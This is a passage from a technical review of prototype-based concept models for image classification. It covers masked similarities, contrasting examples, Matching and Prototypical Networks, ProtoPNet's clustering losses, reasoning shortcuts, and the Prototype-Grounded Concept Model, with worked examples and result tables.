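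Applied to the concept formula, the similarity to prototype j for concept k would be

s_jk = cos(m_k ⊙ z, m_k ⊙ p_j)

where m_k is the mask for concept k and ⊙ multiplies the numbers in matching positions. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for round objects and −1 for others, and the second is 1 for edible objects and −1 for others. The banana is at (−1, 1) and the apple at (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. With the mask (1, 0) for "round" it is −1, and with the mask (0, 1) for "edible" it is 1. The model can now treat the apple as strong evidence that the banana is edible without also treating it as evidence that the banana is round.

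Veit and colleagues tested their masks on 50,000 pictures of shoes, which they compared by type, intended gender, heel height and closing mechanism. Each test was to pick which of two shoes was more like a third in one of these respects, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Method | Wrong answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One embedding space without masks | 23.72 |
| Four separate networks | 11.35 |
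| Fixed masks, a quarter of the coordinates each | 10.79 |
| Learned masks | 10.73 |

Masks more than halved the error of the single space, and they did slightly better than four complete networks while using far fewer computing resources. Learned masks needed more training data than fixed ones, but they could share useful coordinates between the four respects. Training a single space on conflicting comparisons also damaged the encoder's features. When Veit and colleagues reused them to recognise 30 shoe brands, accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 54.0% before this training and 53.7% for the version with masks. These results are strong evidence that one space represents several kinds of similarity poorly, although the experiments used Euclidean distance and didn't produce concept scores.

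In *Interpretable Concept-Based Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning*, Zarei and Komeili (2022) gave each of 15 bird parts, such as the beak and the wings, its own embedding space. The parts share the encoder's early layers, but each has its own final layers. For a new photograph, the model finds the most likely location of each part and compares the embedding there with that part's average embedding for each species. To predict the species, it combines these distances, giving more weight to the parts it detected with more confidence.

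With five example photographs for each of five species, this model was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.1% for ordinary Prototypical Networks, which use one space. With one photograph per species, the figures were 57.9% and 57.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Zarei and Komeili suggest that missing parts hurt the model's one-photograph result, because a single photograph may not show the bird's legs, for example, so the model has to substitute an average over the whole image.

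They also tried their encoder design in COMET, an earlier system that needs the location of each part in the test photographs too. COMET's accuracy with five examples had been 85.3%, whether it used one network for all the parts or a separate network for each. Sharing the early layers and separating the last ones raised accuracy from 85.3% to 87.3% with five examples, and from 67.9% to 71.9% with one. A partly shared encoder seems better than a fully shared or fully separate one.

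Zarei and Komeili call the parts "concepts", but their model predicts a species and doesn't report whether a property such as "black wings" is present. A space for wings can still mix their colour with their pattern. Solving the banana problem requires separating by property, as in the shoe experiment, rather than by part.

Comparing the input with the prototypes separately for each concept also makes the model harder to inspect. With 350 prototypes and 112 concepts, one input involves 39,200 similarities instead of 350, and the closest example for "round" may differ from the closest one for "edible". Correcting one concept would no longer automatically adjust the others, because they would not share prototype weights.

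### Contrasting examples

A developer can also keep the shared space and add examples that break the misleading association. In the banana example, the only edible prototype is round. Suppose the developer adds a cucumber, labelled edible and not round, and the cosine similarity between the banana and the cucumber is 0.8. At β = 10, the banana's score for "round" falls from 0.98 to 0.27, and its score for "edible" rises to 0.99.

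A positive and a negative prototype contrast best when they differ in only one property. With one of each, the score depends on the difference between their scaled embeddings, so anything they have in common cancels. In the embedding with one coordinate for shape and one for edibility, the apple at (1, 1) and the book at (−1, −1) differ in both properties. A model with only these two prototypes therefore gives the banana and the ball 0.5 each for "round". If a cube of apple at (−1, 1) replaces the book, the prototypes differ only in shape, and the banana scores below 0.001 and the ball above 0.999.

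This works only if the encoder represents the difference. If an orange has a cosine of 0.90 with the apple and 0.89 with the cube, the pair gives it a score of only 0.52 at β = 10. A developer can therefore use contrasting pairs to test the encoder before adding them to the model. Ritter and colleagues built triples that could be used in this way for shape and colour, although they didn't use them as concept prototypes.

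### Concepts that always occur together

A count of the labels can reveal where contrasting examples are missing. For "round" and "edible", the four original prototypes fall into these groups:

| | Edible | Not edible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round | Apple | Ball |
| Not round | None | Fridge, book |

The banana belongs in the empty cell. The earlier limit on which combinations of scores a shared set can produce has a simple form for any two concepts k and l:

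c_k − c_l = Σ_j w_j (π_jk − π_jl)

Only prototypes with different labels for the two concepts contribute to this sum. The ball is the only prototype labelled differently for "round" and "edible", and it has 0.7% of the weight for the banana, so the banana's scores for the two concepts differ by 0.007. If two concepts had the same label in every prototype, their scores would be identical for every input, regardless of the encoder.

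A set of 112 concepts has 6,216 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Some empty cells are harmless because the combination is impossible, so a person has to decide which ones to fill. A cell with one example may also need more if that example is far from most inputs of its kind.

Sometimes the dataset has no example that separates two concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues describe the concepts in the bird photographs as strongly correlated. When every bird gets the majority labels of its species, as in the original concept bottleneck experiments, 200 species provide at most 200 different rows of labels. If two attributes agree in all of those rows, more photographs from the same dataset won't separate them. The developer would need labels for individual birds or pictures of other species.

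The count also misses properties that nobody has labelled. If all the round prototypes have a white background and all the others a dark one, every cell in the table for "round" and "edible" could be filled even though the encoder is matching backgrounds rather than shapes. Someone looking at the pictures may notice the pattern. The developer can then label the background, repeat the count, and add a round object on a dark background and a non-round one, such as a book, on a white background.

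## Training the encoder so that closeness tracks the concept

A comparison with prototypes works only if the encoder places examples of a concept near one another, and an encoder trained for another purpose may not do this. Suppose a network has learned to tell food from other objects. Its embeddings might have a first coordinate of 3 for food and −3 for everything else, and a second coordinate of 1 for round objects and −1 for the rest. An orange at (3, 1) then has a cosine of 0.8 with a banana at (3, −1), but −0.8 with a ball at (−3, 1). If the ball and the banana are the only prototypes, the orange scores 0.17 for "round" at β = 1 and almost 0 at β = 10. The embeddings record roundness, but their closeness depends mostly on whether the objects are food.

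Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, object to methods that search a finished network for concepts because the network wasn't trained to group its embeddings by concept, so the examples of a concept may not form a cluster.

Training on concept labels can correct this. For an image that has the concept, the usual training error is −log c, where c is the concept score. A small increase in the image's cosine with prototype j changes log c at the rate

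∂ log c / ∂s_j = β w_j (π_j / c − 1)

This is positive for prototypes that have the concept and negative for the others, so training moves the orange towards the ball and away from the banana. The total pull towards the positive prototypes and the total push away from the negative ones both equal β(1 − c). For the orange at β = 1, each is 0.83, and both shrink towards 0 as its score approaches 1. Each positive prototype's share of the pull is proportional to its weight, so a pea moves mainly towards a stored pea and can stay far from a lorry wheel.

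This fails if the image being scored is also one of the prototypes. Its cosine similarity with itself is always 1, so at a high β it gets the right score even if the encoder arranges all the other images badly.

### Episodes that imitate the test

The training method for Matching Networks avoids this problem by keeping the two roles apart. Vinyals and colleagues trained the encoder in many short exercises, called episodes, each of which has the same form as the final test:

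1. Draw a few classes at random, for example five.
2. Draw a small labelled set with a few images from each class.
3. Draw a separate batch of images from the same classes.
4. Predict the class of each image in the batch by comparing it with the labelled set.
5. Adjust the encoder to raise the log-probability of the correct classes.

The next episode uses different classes and different labelled images, so the encoder has to produce embeddings in which images of the same class are close, rather than memorise a fixed response to each class. This should also help with classes that appear only after training. A concept model could use the same procedure, with each episode drawing a concept, a few images with and without it, and a separate batch of images to score.

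Vinyals and colleagues compared this training with cosine matching on the features of an ordinary classifier. Each test had five new classes with one labelled example of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. miniImageNet, which they created for these experiments, has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, 20 of which they set aside for testing. For the two larger tests, they removed 118 classes from ImageNet before training. The figures are percentage accuracies.

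| Test classes | Ordinary classifier's features | Matching Networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniImageNet | 36.6 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, random classes | 87.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet, dog breeds | 59.8 | 58.8 |

These results date from 2016 and are now of historical interest, but they show what the change in training achieved. In the ImageNet tests, both methods started from the same Inception network, but Matching Networks also used its more elaborate version, in which each embedding depends on the other labelled examples. Training in episodes may therefore not account for the whole gain.

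When the classifier's features failed, they sometimes matched almost everything to one labelled image, often cluttered or nearly uniform in colour, with that image acting as a hub. Matching Networks largely avoided this failure, which suggests that training on episodes can weaken hubs as well as tighten clusters.

The dog breeds are the exception. No dogs appeared in training, and the training episodes contained random classes, such as a bird, a bus and a mushroom, which differ in many obvious ways, while the test required the model to tell one breed from another. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that this mismatch caused the failure and proposed drawing similar classes in each episode, but left the experiment to future work. If they are right, training episodes for "round" also need close negative examples, such as eggs and rugby balls.

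### Averages and the assumption of one cluster

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, kept the episodes of Matching Networks but replaced the labelled examples of each class with their average:

c_k = (1 / n_k) Σ f(x_i)

Here f is the encoder, the sum covers the n_k labelled examples of class k, and c_k is now a point in the embedding space rather than a concept score. The probability of class k for a new input x is

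P(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σ_l exp(−‖f(x) − c_l‖²)

With one example per class, the average is the example itself, and the two designs are identical if they use the same distance.

The method assumes that the encoder can gather each class into a single cluster. Expanding the squared distance shows how much depends on this:

−‖z − c_k‖² = −‖z‖² + 2 c_k · z − ‖c_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a linear classifier with weights 2c_k and a constant term −‖c_k‖². A concept model with one average for "round" and one for "not round" would therefore have the limits of a linear head, and training would have to bring the pea and the lorry wheel close together in the encoder's output. "Not round" is even harder, because fridges, books and bananas have little in common except that they aren't round.

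Snell and colleagues chose squared Euclidean distance because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples. A plain average doesn't always have the highest total cosine with them. For example, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the longer embedding and only 0.24 with the shorter. Scaling both embeddings to length 1 before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each and the highest total cosine of any direction.

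The choice of distance made a large difference to accuracy on miniImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy on five new classes, after training with 20 classes per episode.

| Method | Cosine | Squared Euclidean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either design, one example per class | 43.6 | 49.2 |
| Matching Networks, five examples | 55.8 | 63.7 |
| Prototypical Networks, five examples | 51.5 | 68.2 |

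Averaging raised accuracy with squared Euclidean distance and lowered it with cosine, whereas cosine usually did better in comparisons between versions of ProtoPNet. One likely reason for the difference is that the formula has no sharpness factor, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. With 20 classes, cosine then can't give the correct class a probability above 0.28, even for a perfect match, while squared distances can grow until that probability is as close to 1 as necessary. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how cosine performs with a well-chosen β.

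With one example per class, increasing the number of classes in each training episode from 5 to 30 also raised accuracy from 46.1% to 49.4%, although the test still had five classes. Snell and colleagues suggest that training with more classes forces the encoder to make finer distinctions. With five examples per class, the benefit peaked at 20 classes. Matching Networks reached 41.2% in 2016, but on a version of miniImageNet with a different set of 100 classes, so that figure is not directly comparable with 49.4%.

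### Clustering and separation losses

ProtoPNet learns its prototypes as free vectors, so its training has to give both the encoder and the prototypes a reason to form clusters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, gave each bird species ten prototypes and divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches. They then minimised

classification error + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

The clustering loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all the images. The separation loss, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of other species, with a minus sign. If a crow photograph's smallest squared distance is 0.2 to a crow prototype and 0.5 to a blackbird prototype, it contributes 0.2 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep. Lowering the two losses moves the photograph's patches closer to the crow prototype and further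 from the blackbird one.

Clst uses only the smallest distance, so only one patch has to match one prototype of the species. The other nine prototypes can represent other parts or plumages, so the method doesn't require each class to form a single cluster.

Chen and colleagues also kept the last layer fixed during this stage. Similarity to a prototype adds its full value to the score of the prototype's species and subtracts half its value from the score of every other species. Training therefore can't compensate for a badly arranged embedding space by adjusting the last layer, and has to improve the arrangement.

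These losses would work against many concepts if applied unchanged. Crows and blackbirds both have black wings, so a crow prototype that showed a black wing would also match blackbirds, and both the separation loss and the negative weights would penalise it. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted prototypes that are typical of one species. A concept such as "black wing" instead requires a region of the embedding space that several species share.

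A concept model could keep the form of the losses but replace species labels with concept labels. For an image with black wings, Clst would use the nearest prototype labelled 1 for "black wing", and Sep would use the nearest one labelled 0. The losses for different concepts can then conflict. The losses for "round" pull the apple and the ball together, while those for "edible" push them apart, so the model may still need a separate comparison for each concept.

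### Replacing learned vectors with real patches

After this stage, Chen and colleagues replace each learned vector with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so every prototype the model uses in its calculations corresponds to a real picture. Finally, they retrain the last layer with the encoder and prototypes fixed, which brings most of the negative weights close to zero.

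Replacement can change predictions, because the new vector is not quite the one that training chose. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short way, compared with their distances from the input's patches, and if the score of the correct species leads the next by at least

2 m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m′ is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2. With ten prototypes per species, the theorem therefore requires a lead of more than 13.9, however little the prototypes move. It also assumes weights of zero between prototypes and other species, whereas training starts them at −0.5. The guarantee is too weak to show that replacement is harmless in practice.

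The concept formula has a simpler bound when it uses cosine similarity. If no prototype turns by more than θ radians, no cosine changes by more than θ. The logarithm of c / (1 − c) then changes by at most 2βθ, provided all the labels are 0 or 1. For a turn of 5 degrees at β = 10, the limit is 1.75, so a score of 0.95 can't fall below 0.77. A developer can measure the angles after replacement and check whether any decision could have changed.

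On the bird photographs, complete ProtoPNet models ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary network to 2.9 points more accurate, across six encoders. This comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the accuracy lost through replacement.

The nearest training patches also help to check each prototype. Chen and colleagues found that when these patches came from a mixture of species, the prototype usually showed background, and the model could discard it automatically. In a concept model, a "round" prototype would be similarly suspect if its nearest neighbours included many objects that are not round.

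Ma and colleagues skip the replacement step. They turn each prototype into a ball, a region around a learned centre, and display several of the training patches inside it. For cosine, the similarity of a patch z to a ball with centre a and radius r is

min(cos(z, a), cos r)

With a radius of 26 degrees, every patch with a cosine above 0.9 gets a score of 0.9, so all the displayed patches match the prototype equally well. To fill the balls, Ma and colleagues change the clustering loss so that each image has to come close to several prototypes of its class. They also penalize large radii to keep the balls compact, and the model removes any ball that ends up empty. They report similar accuracy to the original models.

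### Reasoning shortcuts

Episodes and clustering losses need labels, and labelling every training image for every concept is expensive. Neurosymbolic models are designed to need fewer labels. A neural network predicts the concepts, logical rules compute the final answer from them, and training can use images for which only the final answer is known. In the standard example, the input is a pair of handwritten digits, the concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum. DeepProbLog, one such system, computes the probability that the sum is 6 by adding the probabilities of all the digit pairs that make 6.

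The weakness of this approach is that wrong concepts can satisfy the rules. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the task designed to expose the problem, the pairs of even digits in the training data are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all four sums right. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) addresses such errors, called reasoning shortcuts. Unlike leakage, a shortcut doesn't require the concept predictions to contain hidden information. The predictions can be definite, and the rules can use them correctly, even when the network misreads every digit.

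As a remedy, Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose combining the rules with Prototypical Networks. They label a handful of examples and average the embeddings for each concept to get its prototype. A separate encoder, which they call a prototype extractor, handles each group of mutually exclusive concepts. Digits form one group, while coloured shapes need two, one for shape and one for colour. This prevents a prototype for "red" from influencing the choice between "square" and "circle". Within each group, a softmax over negative squared Euclidean distances gives the concept probabilities. Training alternates between running episodes on the labelled examples, when there are enough of them, and applying the rules to all the other data.

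These results use squared Euclidean distance, so they are limited evidence about cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, this softmax is the same as the concept formula with β = 2. With ten digits, no prototype could then get more than 86% of the weight, so a cosine version would need a larger β to exceed that limit.

### How labelled examples anchor the concepts

Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain the benefit by calculating how the rules move an embedding z during training. Let y_c be the probability of concept c, p_c its prototype, and L the error from the rules. The average of the prototypes, weighted by their probabilities, is

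b = Σ_c y_c p_c

which they call the centre of belief. Differentiating the softmax gives 2 y_c (p_c − b) for the effect of z on y_c, and the chain rule then gives

∇_z L = 2 Σ_c (∂L/∂y_c) y_c (p_c − b)

The factor y_c gives nearby prototypes more weight. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog lies closest to the prototype for "dog", and the rules connect dogs and cats with mammals, ducks with birds, and sharks with fish. The error signals for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" have sizes of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005. In a standard network, all four have a size of about 1.0.

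This derivation is correct, but it doesn't explain what is special about prototypes, because an ordinary softmax layer can have the same gradient. With weight vectors v_c, that layer's gradient is Σ_c (∂L/∂y_c) y_c (v_c − Σ_l y_l v_l), which is identical if v_c = 2p_c. This follows from the expansion of the squared distance above, which turns class averages into a linear classifier. The important difference is probably where the vectors come from. An ordinary layer can learn any weights, so it can treat one labelled picture of a 4 as an exception and classify every other 4 as a 5. In the prototype model, the labelled picture's embedding is the reference point for "4". To classify the other 4s as 5s, the encoder would have to place them closer to the labelled 5 than to the labelled 4, even though they look more like the 4.

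The theoretical result on the number of shortcuts depends on the same idea. Andolfi and Giunchiglia assume that all examples of a concept have the same nearest prototype, though its label might be wrong. One labelled example per concept is then enough to attach the right names, and it rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of those concepts would. But training has to achieve most of what they assume. If an encoder places some handwritten 1s among the 7s, a single labelled 1 can't correct them, so experiments are needed to show whether training groups the examples correctly.

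### Results with few labels

They tested the method on two artificial tasks and one set of driving scenes. In Kand-Logic, each input is three images, each containing three coloured shapes, and the model decides whether all three images follow the same kind of pattern, such as two shapes alike and one different. The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. The concept score is an average over the concepts. The pretrained version first learns from the labelled examples in the usual way, without prototypes.

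| Task and score | DeepProbLog | With pretraining | With prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concepts | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, final answer | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| Kand-Logic, concepts | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, final answer | 33 | 80 | 99 |
| Driving scenes, concepts | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| Driving scenes, final answer | 61 | 52 | 41 |

On the digit task, ordinary DeepProbLog scored 94% on the sums but 4% on the digits, the pattern a shortcut produces. With ten labelled images, one per digit, the prototype version scored 96% on the digits. The pretrained version reached only 55%, even with over 150 additional images made by shifting, rotating or otherwise altering the labelled ones. As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more unlabelled pairs, the prototype models improved, while the pretrained models remained unstable.

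On Kand-Logic, most of the gain in concept F1 came from having labels, since pretraining reached 91% without prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the small further gain from prototypes to the uniform appearance of the shapes. They describe the supervision as one labelled example per concept, but the labelled set has nine items, apparently one for each combination of three shapes and three colours, which would give three examples of each shape and each colour. Prototypes made a larger difference to the final answer, raising its score from 80% to 99%.

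Other remedies sometimes did as well as prototypes on the digits. Labelling every 4 and 9 and adding a term that discourages the model from using only a few concepts also brought DeepProbLog to 96%. The same combination reached only 31% with Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty for breaking the rules, while prototypes reached 98%. The main advantages of prototypes are therefore that they need far fewer labels and work with several kinds of neurosymbolic model. With Semantic Loss, however, they lowered the F1 score for the sums from 99% to 74%.

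Performance also drops quickly when some concepts have no labelled example. The method then places their prototypes at random near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, concept F1 with DeepProbLog fell from 94% to 65% with one unlabelled concept and to 42% with two. This is still better than the 25% without prototypes, but a developer can't rely on the rules to make up for missing labelled examples.

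The driving dataset, BDD-OIA, is a much harder test. It has about 22,500 frames from a car's camera, four actions such as stopping or turning left, and 21 concepts that give reasons for them, such as a red light or a pedestrian. With 126 labelled frames, prototypes doubled the concept F1, but only to 16%, and the reported spreads of 13 and 15 points are larger than the gain. The final answers became worse. The clearest improvement was a fall from 0.82 to 0.35 in concept collapse, which measures how far a model merges different concepts into a few predictions.

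Several features of the data help to explain this. Some concepts appear in fewer than 1% of the frames. The prototype extractors also worked from embeddings from an earlier, fixed network, so they couldn't recover any detail it had discarded. And some labels depend on more than what is visible. For example, two frames show pedestrians crossing the road, but only one is labelled "pedestrian", because the car stopped for the pedestrians in that frame and for a red light in the other. An encoder that places these frames close together because both show pedestrians will get one of the labels wrong.

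## Two complete image models and their results

The Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) follows the concept formula closely but learns both the prototypes and their labels. Colamonaco and colleagues presented it in 2026 and tested it on photographs of faces and birds, pairs of coloured handwritten digits, and the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-Hans3.

The model makes a prediction in five steps:

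1. A segmentation network divides the image into parts and masks everything outside each part. The parts of a face are the skin, hair, lips and nose.
2. An encoder turns each part into an embedding, and a softmax over its similarities to the m prototypes gives the prototype weights.
3. Another network, the concept decoder, computes the labels π_jk of each prototype from that prototype's embedding. These labels are probabilities between 0 and 1.
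4. For each part, the model averages the labels using the weights and rounds every concept score to 0 or 1.
5. A final network predicts the answer from the rounded concepts of all the parts. For the digits, the answer is their sum.

Rounding concept scores (often called using "hard" concepts) limits leakage, because the final network can't use the difference between scores of 0.51 and 0.99. Masking adds a stronger guarantee. If the model predicts "blond hair" from only the hair region, the prediction can't depend on the person's lips.

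The bird model lacks this guarantee because it treats the whole photograph as one part. For the digits and faces, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a segmentation network on known outlines. CLEVR-Hans3 has no outlines, so they used the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network.

Only the bird model compares embeddings by cosine, with a sharpness of 25. The other three use the dot product, which also depends on the embeddings' lengths:

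z · p_j = ‖z‖ ‖p_j‖ cos(z, p_j)

The cosine is multiplied by the lengths of the input and the prototype, so the product of the lengths acts as a separate sharpness for each prototype. Suppose an input of length 2 has a cosine of 0.9 with a prototype of length 2 and 0.6 with a prototype of length 4. The dot products are 3.6 and 4.8, so the second prototype gets 77% of the weight, although the first is closer to the input in direction. The results on digits, faces and scenes therefore support comparison with prototypes in general, but not cosine in particular.

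### The training objective

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the image parts, the concept labels and the final answer. If w_ij is the weight of prototype j for part i, the bound is

Σ_i Σ_j w_ij [log p(c_i | j) + log p(x_i | j)] + log p(y | c) − Σ_i KL(w_i ‖ uniform)

The concept term, log p(c_i | j), is high if prototype j's labels match the true concepts c_i of the part. It averages the logarithms for each prototype, whereas the usual training error takes the logarithm of the averaged score. For example, if a round object has 90% of its weight on a prototype with a label of 0.99 for "round" and 10% on one with a label of 0.01, its score is 0.89 and the usual error is 0.11. The PGCM formula gives an error of 0.47, almost all of it from the second prototype. The PGCM formula therefore pushes the model harder to take weight away from every prototype whose labels don't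 fit.

The reconstruction term, log p(x_i | j), is higher when prototype j looks more like the part x_i. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture μ_j, and the term equals −‖x_i − μ_j‖² apart from constants, so it compares the two images pixel by pixel. A red 3 and a blue 3 are far apart by this measure, which helps explain why the digit model learned separate prototypes for different colours and positions.

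The task term, log p(y | c), rewards correct final answers, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

The last term penalises uneven weights. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals

KL(w_i ‖ uniform) = log m + Σ_j w_ij log w_ij

With 30 prototypes, the KL term is 0 if they all have the same weight and 3.4 if one has all the weight. Colamonaco and colleagues use it to keep the model trying different prototypes instead of settling on a few too early. It works against the concept term, which favours concentrating the weight on prototypes with the right labels. They also multiply the reconstruction and KL terms by adjustable factors to balance the objective.

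### Keeping the pictures honest

A learned prototype could contain information that its picture doesn't show. For example, its embedding might identify a 3 while the decoder produced an unreadable smudge. To prevent this, the model turns each prototype into its picture and passes the picture back through the encoder:

p′_j = encoder(decoder(p_j))

It then uses p′_j instead of p_j for both the similarities and the labels, so any information that affects a prediction has to be in the picture. The encoder may still respond to a detail that a person would overlook, such as a faint texture.

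Halfway through training, Colamonaco and colleagues replace each prototype with the training-image part whose embedding has the highest dot product with that prototype. They keep these parts fixed for the remaining epochs while the encoder and the other networks continue to learn. The model therefore has more chance to adapt than ProtoPNet, which trains only its last layer after the replacement.

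The finished model has a "concept alignment table", in which each row pairs one prototype's picture with its concepts. One row of the face table shows a hair region with the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". A reader can check whether the labels in a row fit the picture, or collect all the pictures labelled "blond hair" to see what the model treats as blond hair.

The work grows with the number of prototypes and concepts. The digit table has 300 entries (30 rows by 10 columns), while the bird table has 39,200 (350 rows by 112 columns). Each picture in the bird table is of a whole bird, so the row doesn't show which part of the picture supports "black wing". The bird model also trains on embeddings from an earlier network. Its decoder reconstructs those embeddings instead of photographs, so re-encoding can't guarantee that a learned prototype contains only visible information.

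### Accuracy

The table compares the PGCM with an ordinary network, a standard concept bottleneck model, a concept residual model and a memory reasoner. The last two have a side channel, which passes information to the final step without going through the concepts. This channel is a learned vector in the concept residual model and a choice among learned logical rules in the memory reasoner. Concept accuracy is balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

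| Model | Digits, concepts | Digits, answer | Faces, concepts | Faces, answer | Birds, concepts | Birds, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | – | 99.2 | – | 84.7 | – | 64.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.2 | 99.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 89.9 | 63.6 |
| Concept residual model | 99.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 64.9 |
| Memory reasoner | 99.0 | 99.2 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 63.0 |
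| PGCM | 99.2 | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 63.4 |

The PGCM matches the concept bottleneck model on digits and birds. In their conference slides, Colamonaco and colleagues give its bird concept accuracy as 90.7% instead of 90.0%, but the difference would not change the conclusion much.

On faces, the PGCM's concept accuracy is 2.8 percentage points lower, which is well outside the variation between runs. Colamonaco and colleagues expect some loss because a fixed set of prototypes limits what the model can represent. They attribute the lower accuracy on the final answers to the lower concept accuracy. The face model has 120 prototypes for four regions, an average of 30 per region. Hair varies in colour, length and style, so 30 examples may not cover every combination of labels. A larger set might help, as it did on CLEVR-Hans3, where both concept accuracy and final-answer accuracy improved.

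Colamonaco and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 network for 200 epochs to predict both species and concepts from the photographs. They then removed its output layers and gave the resulting embeddings to every concept model. The tie on birds therefore shows that 350 prototypes can extract about as much from a good embedding as an ordinary concept predictor can, but not that the PGCM could learn such an embedding itself.

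### Correcting a trained model

The strongest evidence for the alignment table comes from an experiment with wrong labels. Colamonaco and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training and validation images. Some of the resulting prototypes had the wrong concept label, such as a clear picture of one digit labelled as another. They then removed these prototypes or corrected their labels, and tested the model on correctly labelled images.

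| Correction | Concept accuracy before (%) | Concept accuracy after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing wrong prototypes | 92.9 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.9 |
| Correcting their labels | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 1.4 |

A model trained on correct labels reached 99.2%, so removing prototypes recovered nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy and relabelling almost four fifths. The difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs. Relabelling has the advantage of keeping the full variety of pictures.

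To get these gains, someone had to check only 30 pictures instead of the whole training set, and the model didn't need retraining. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the same mislabelled images would affect thousands of weights that a person can't correct individually. But a wrong label for the shape of a bird's bill would be much harder to spot than a mislabelled digit.

A person can also add a prototype by supplying a picture. The encoder and concept decoder then compute its embedding and labels. For a single prediction, the person can assign all the weight to one prototype or remove a prototype that doesn't resemble the input.

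Colamonaco and colleagues also compared two ways of correcting a concept: ignoring every prototype that contradicts the correction, and changing only the corrected concept. They corrected the concepts in a random order and measured accuracy after each correction. Ignoring contradictory prototypes helped on the digits and especially on the birds, but changing only the corrected concept worked better on the faces.

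The structure of the bird labels probably explains much of this advantage. If all birds of a species have the same labels, each correction rules out the species that don't fit, and the remaining prototypes supply the other labels. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 possibilities, so in the best case eight corrections could identify one of the 200 species and fix all 112 concepts. Face labels don't have this structure, because knowing that someone has blond hair doesn't determine whether it is wavy.

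Colamonaco and colleagues also tried to make the models more responsive to corrections by giving each predicted concept a 20% chance of being replaced with its true value during training. The models with a side channel still responded little to corrections, because part of their answer doesn't depend on the concepts.

### Does "red" mean "looks like a red prototype"?

The description of "red" mentioned earlier, as active if and only if part of the image looks like at least one red prototype, would be a very clear explanation. But the model actually applies a different rule:

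concept k is active if Σ_j w_j π_jk > 0.5

The two can disagree even when one prototype has most of the weight. Suppose an input has a cosine of 0.85 with a red prototype and 0.95 with a brown one. At β = 25, the red prototype gets only 8% of the weight, so the model predicts "not red", although the input looks a lot like a red prototype. When one prototype has more than half of the weight and all its labels are 0 or 1, the model predicts that prototype's labels. It is then more accurate to say that "red" is active if and only if the input looks most like a red prototype.

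Even that description can fail when no prototype has a majority, because several slightly less similar prototypes can together outweigh the closest one, as in the earlier example with three negative prototypes. With 350 prototypes and β = 25, the closest one is certain to have a majority only if its cosine is at least 0.24 higher than every other prototype's.

Labels between 0 and 1 cause a similar problem. If a prototype with a label of 0.8 for "red" has 60% of the weight and the rest goes to prototypes with a label of 0, the score is 0.48. The softmax also distributes all the weight among the prototypes even when the input resembles none of them, so a concept can be active without a close match.

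How often these cases occur depends on how concentrated the weights are. In the example that Colamonaco and colleagues use to explain the model, one prototype gets all the weight. A developer could check how typical this is by counting the test images for which one prototype has more than half the weight. The developer could also use only the closest prototype to make predictions, which would make the "looks most like" description exact but could lower accuracy.

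### Are the bird concepts read off the species?

The bird model processes the whole photograph with an encoder already trained to recognise species, so it could use the shortcut described earlier and infer the labels from the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to suspect this in their audit of the bird dataset (usually abbreviated CUB), *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They did not test the PGCM itself, so the evidence is indirect.

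They first compared the species labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, with the original labels for each photograph. The two sets agreed in about 82% of cases. Many disagreements arise because a part is hidden, or because the sexes or plumages of a species differ. In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the annotator had marked the concept as present in the photograph, but the species label for it was "absent".

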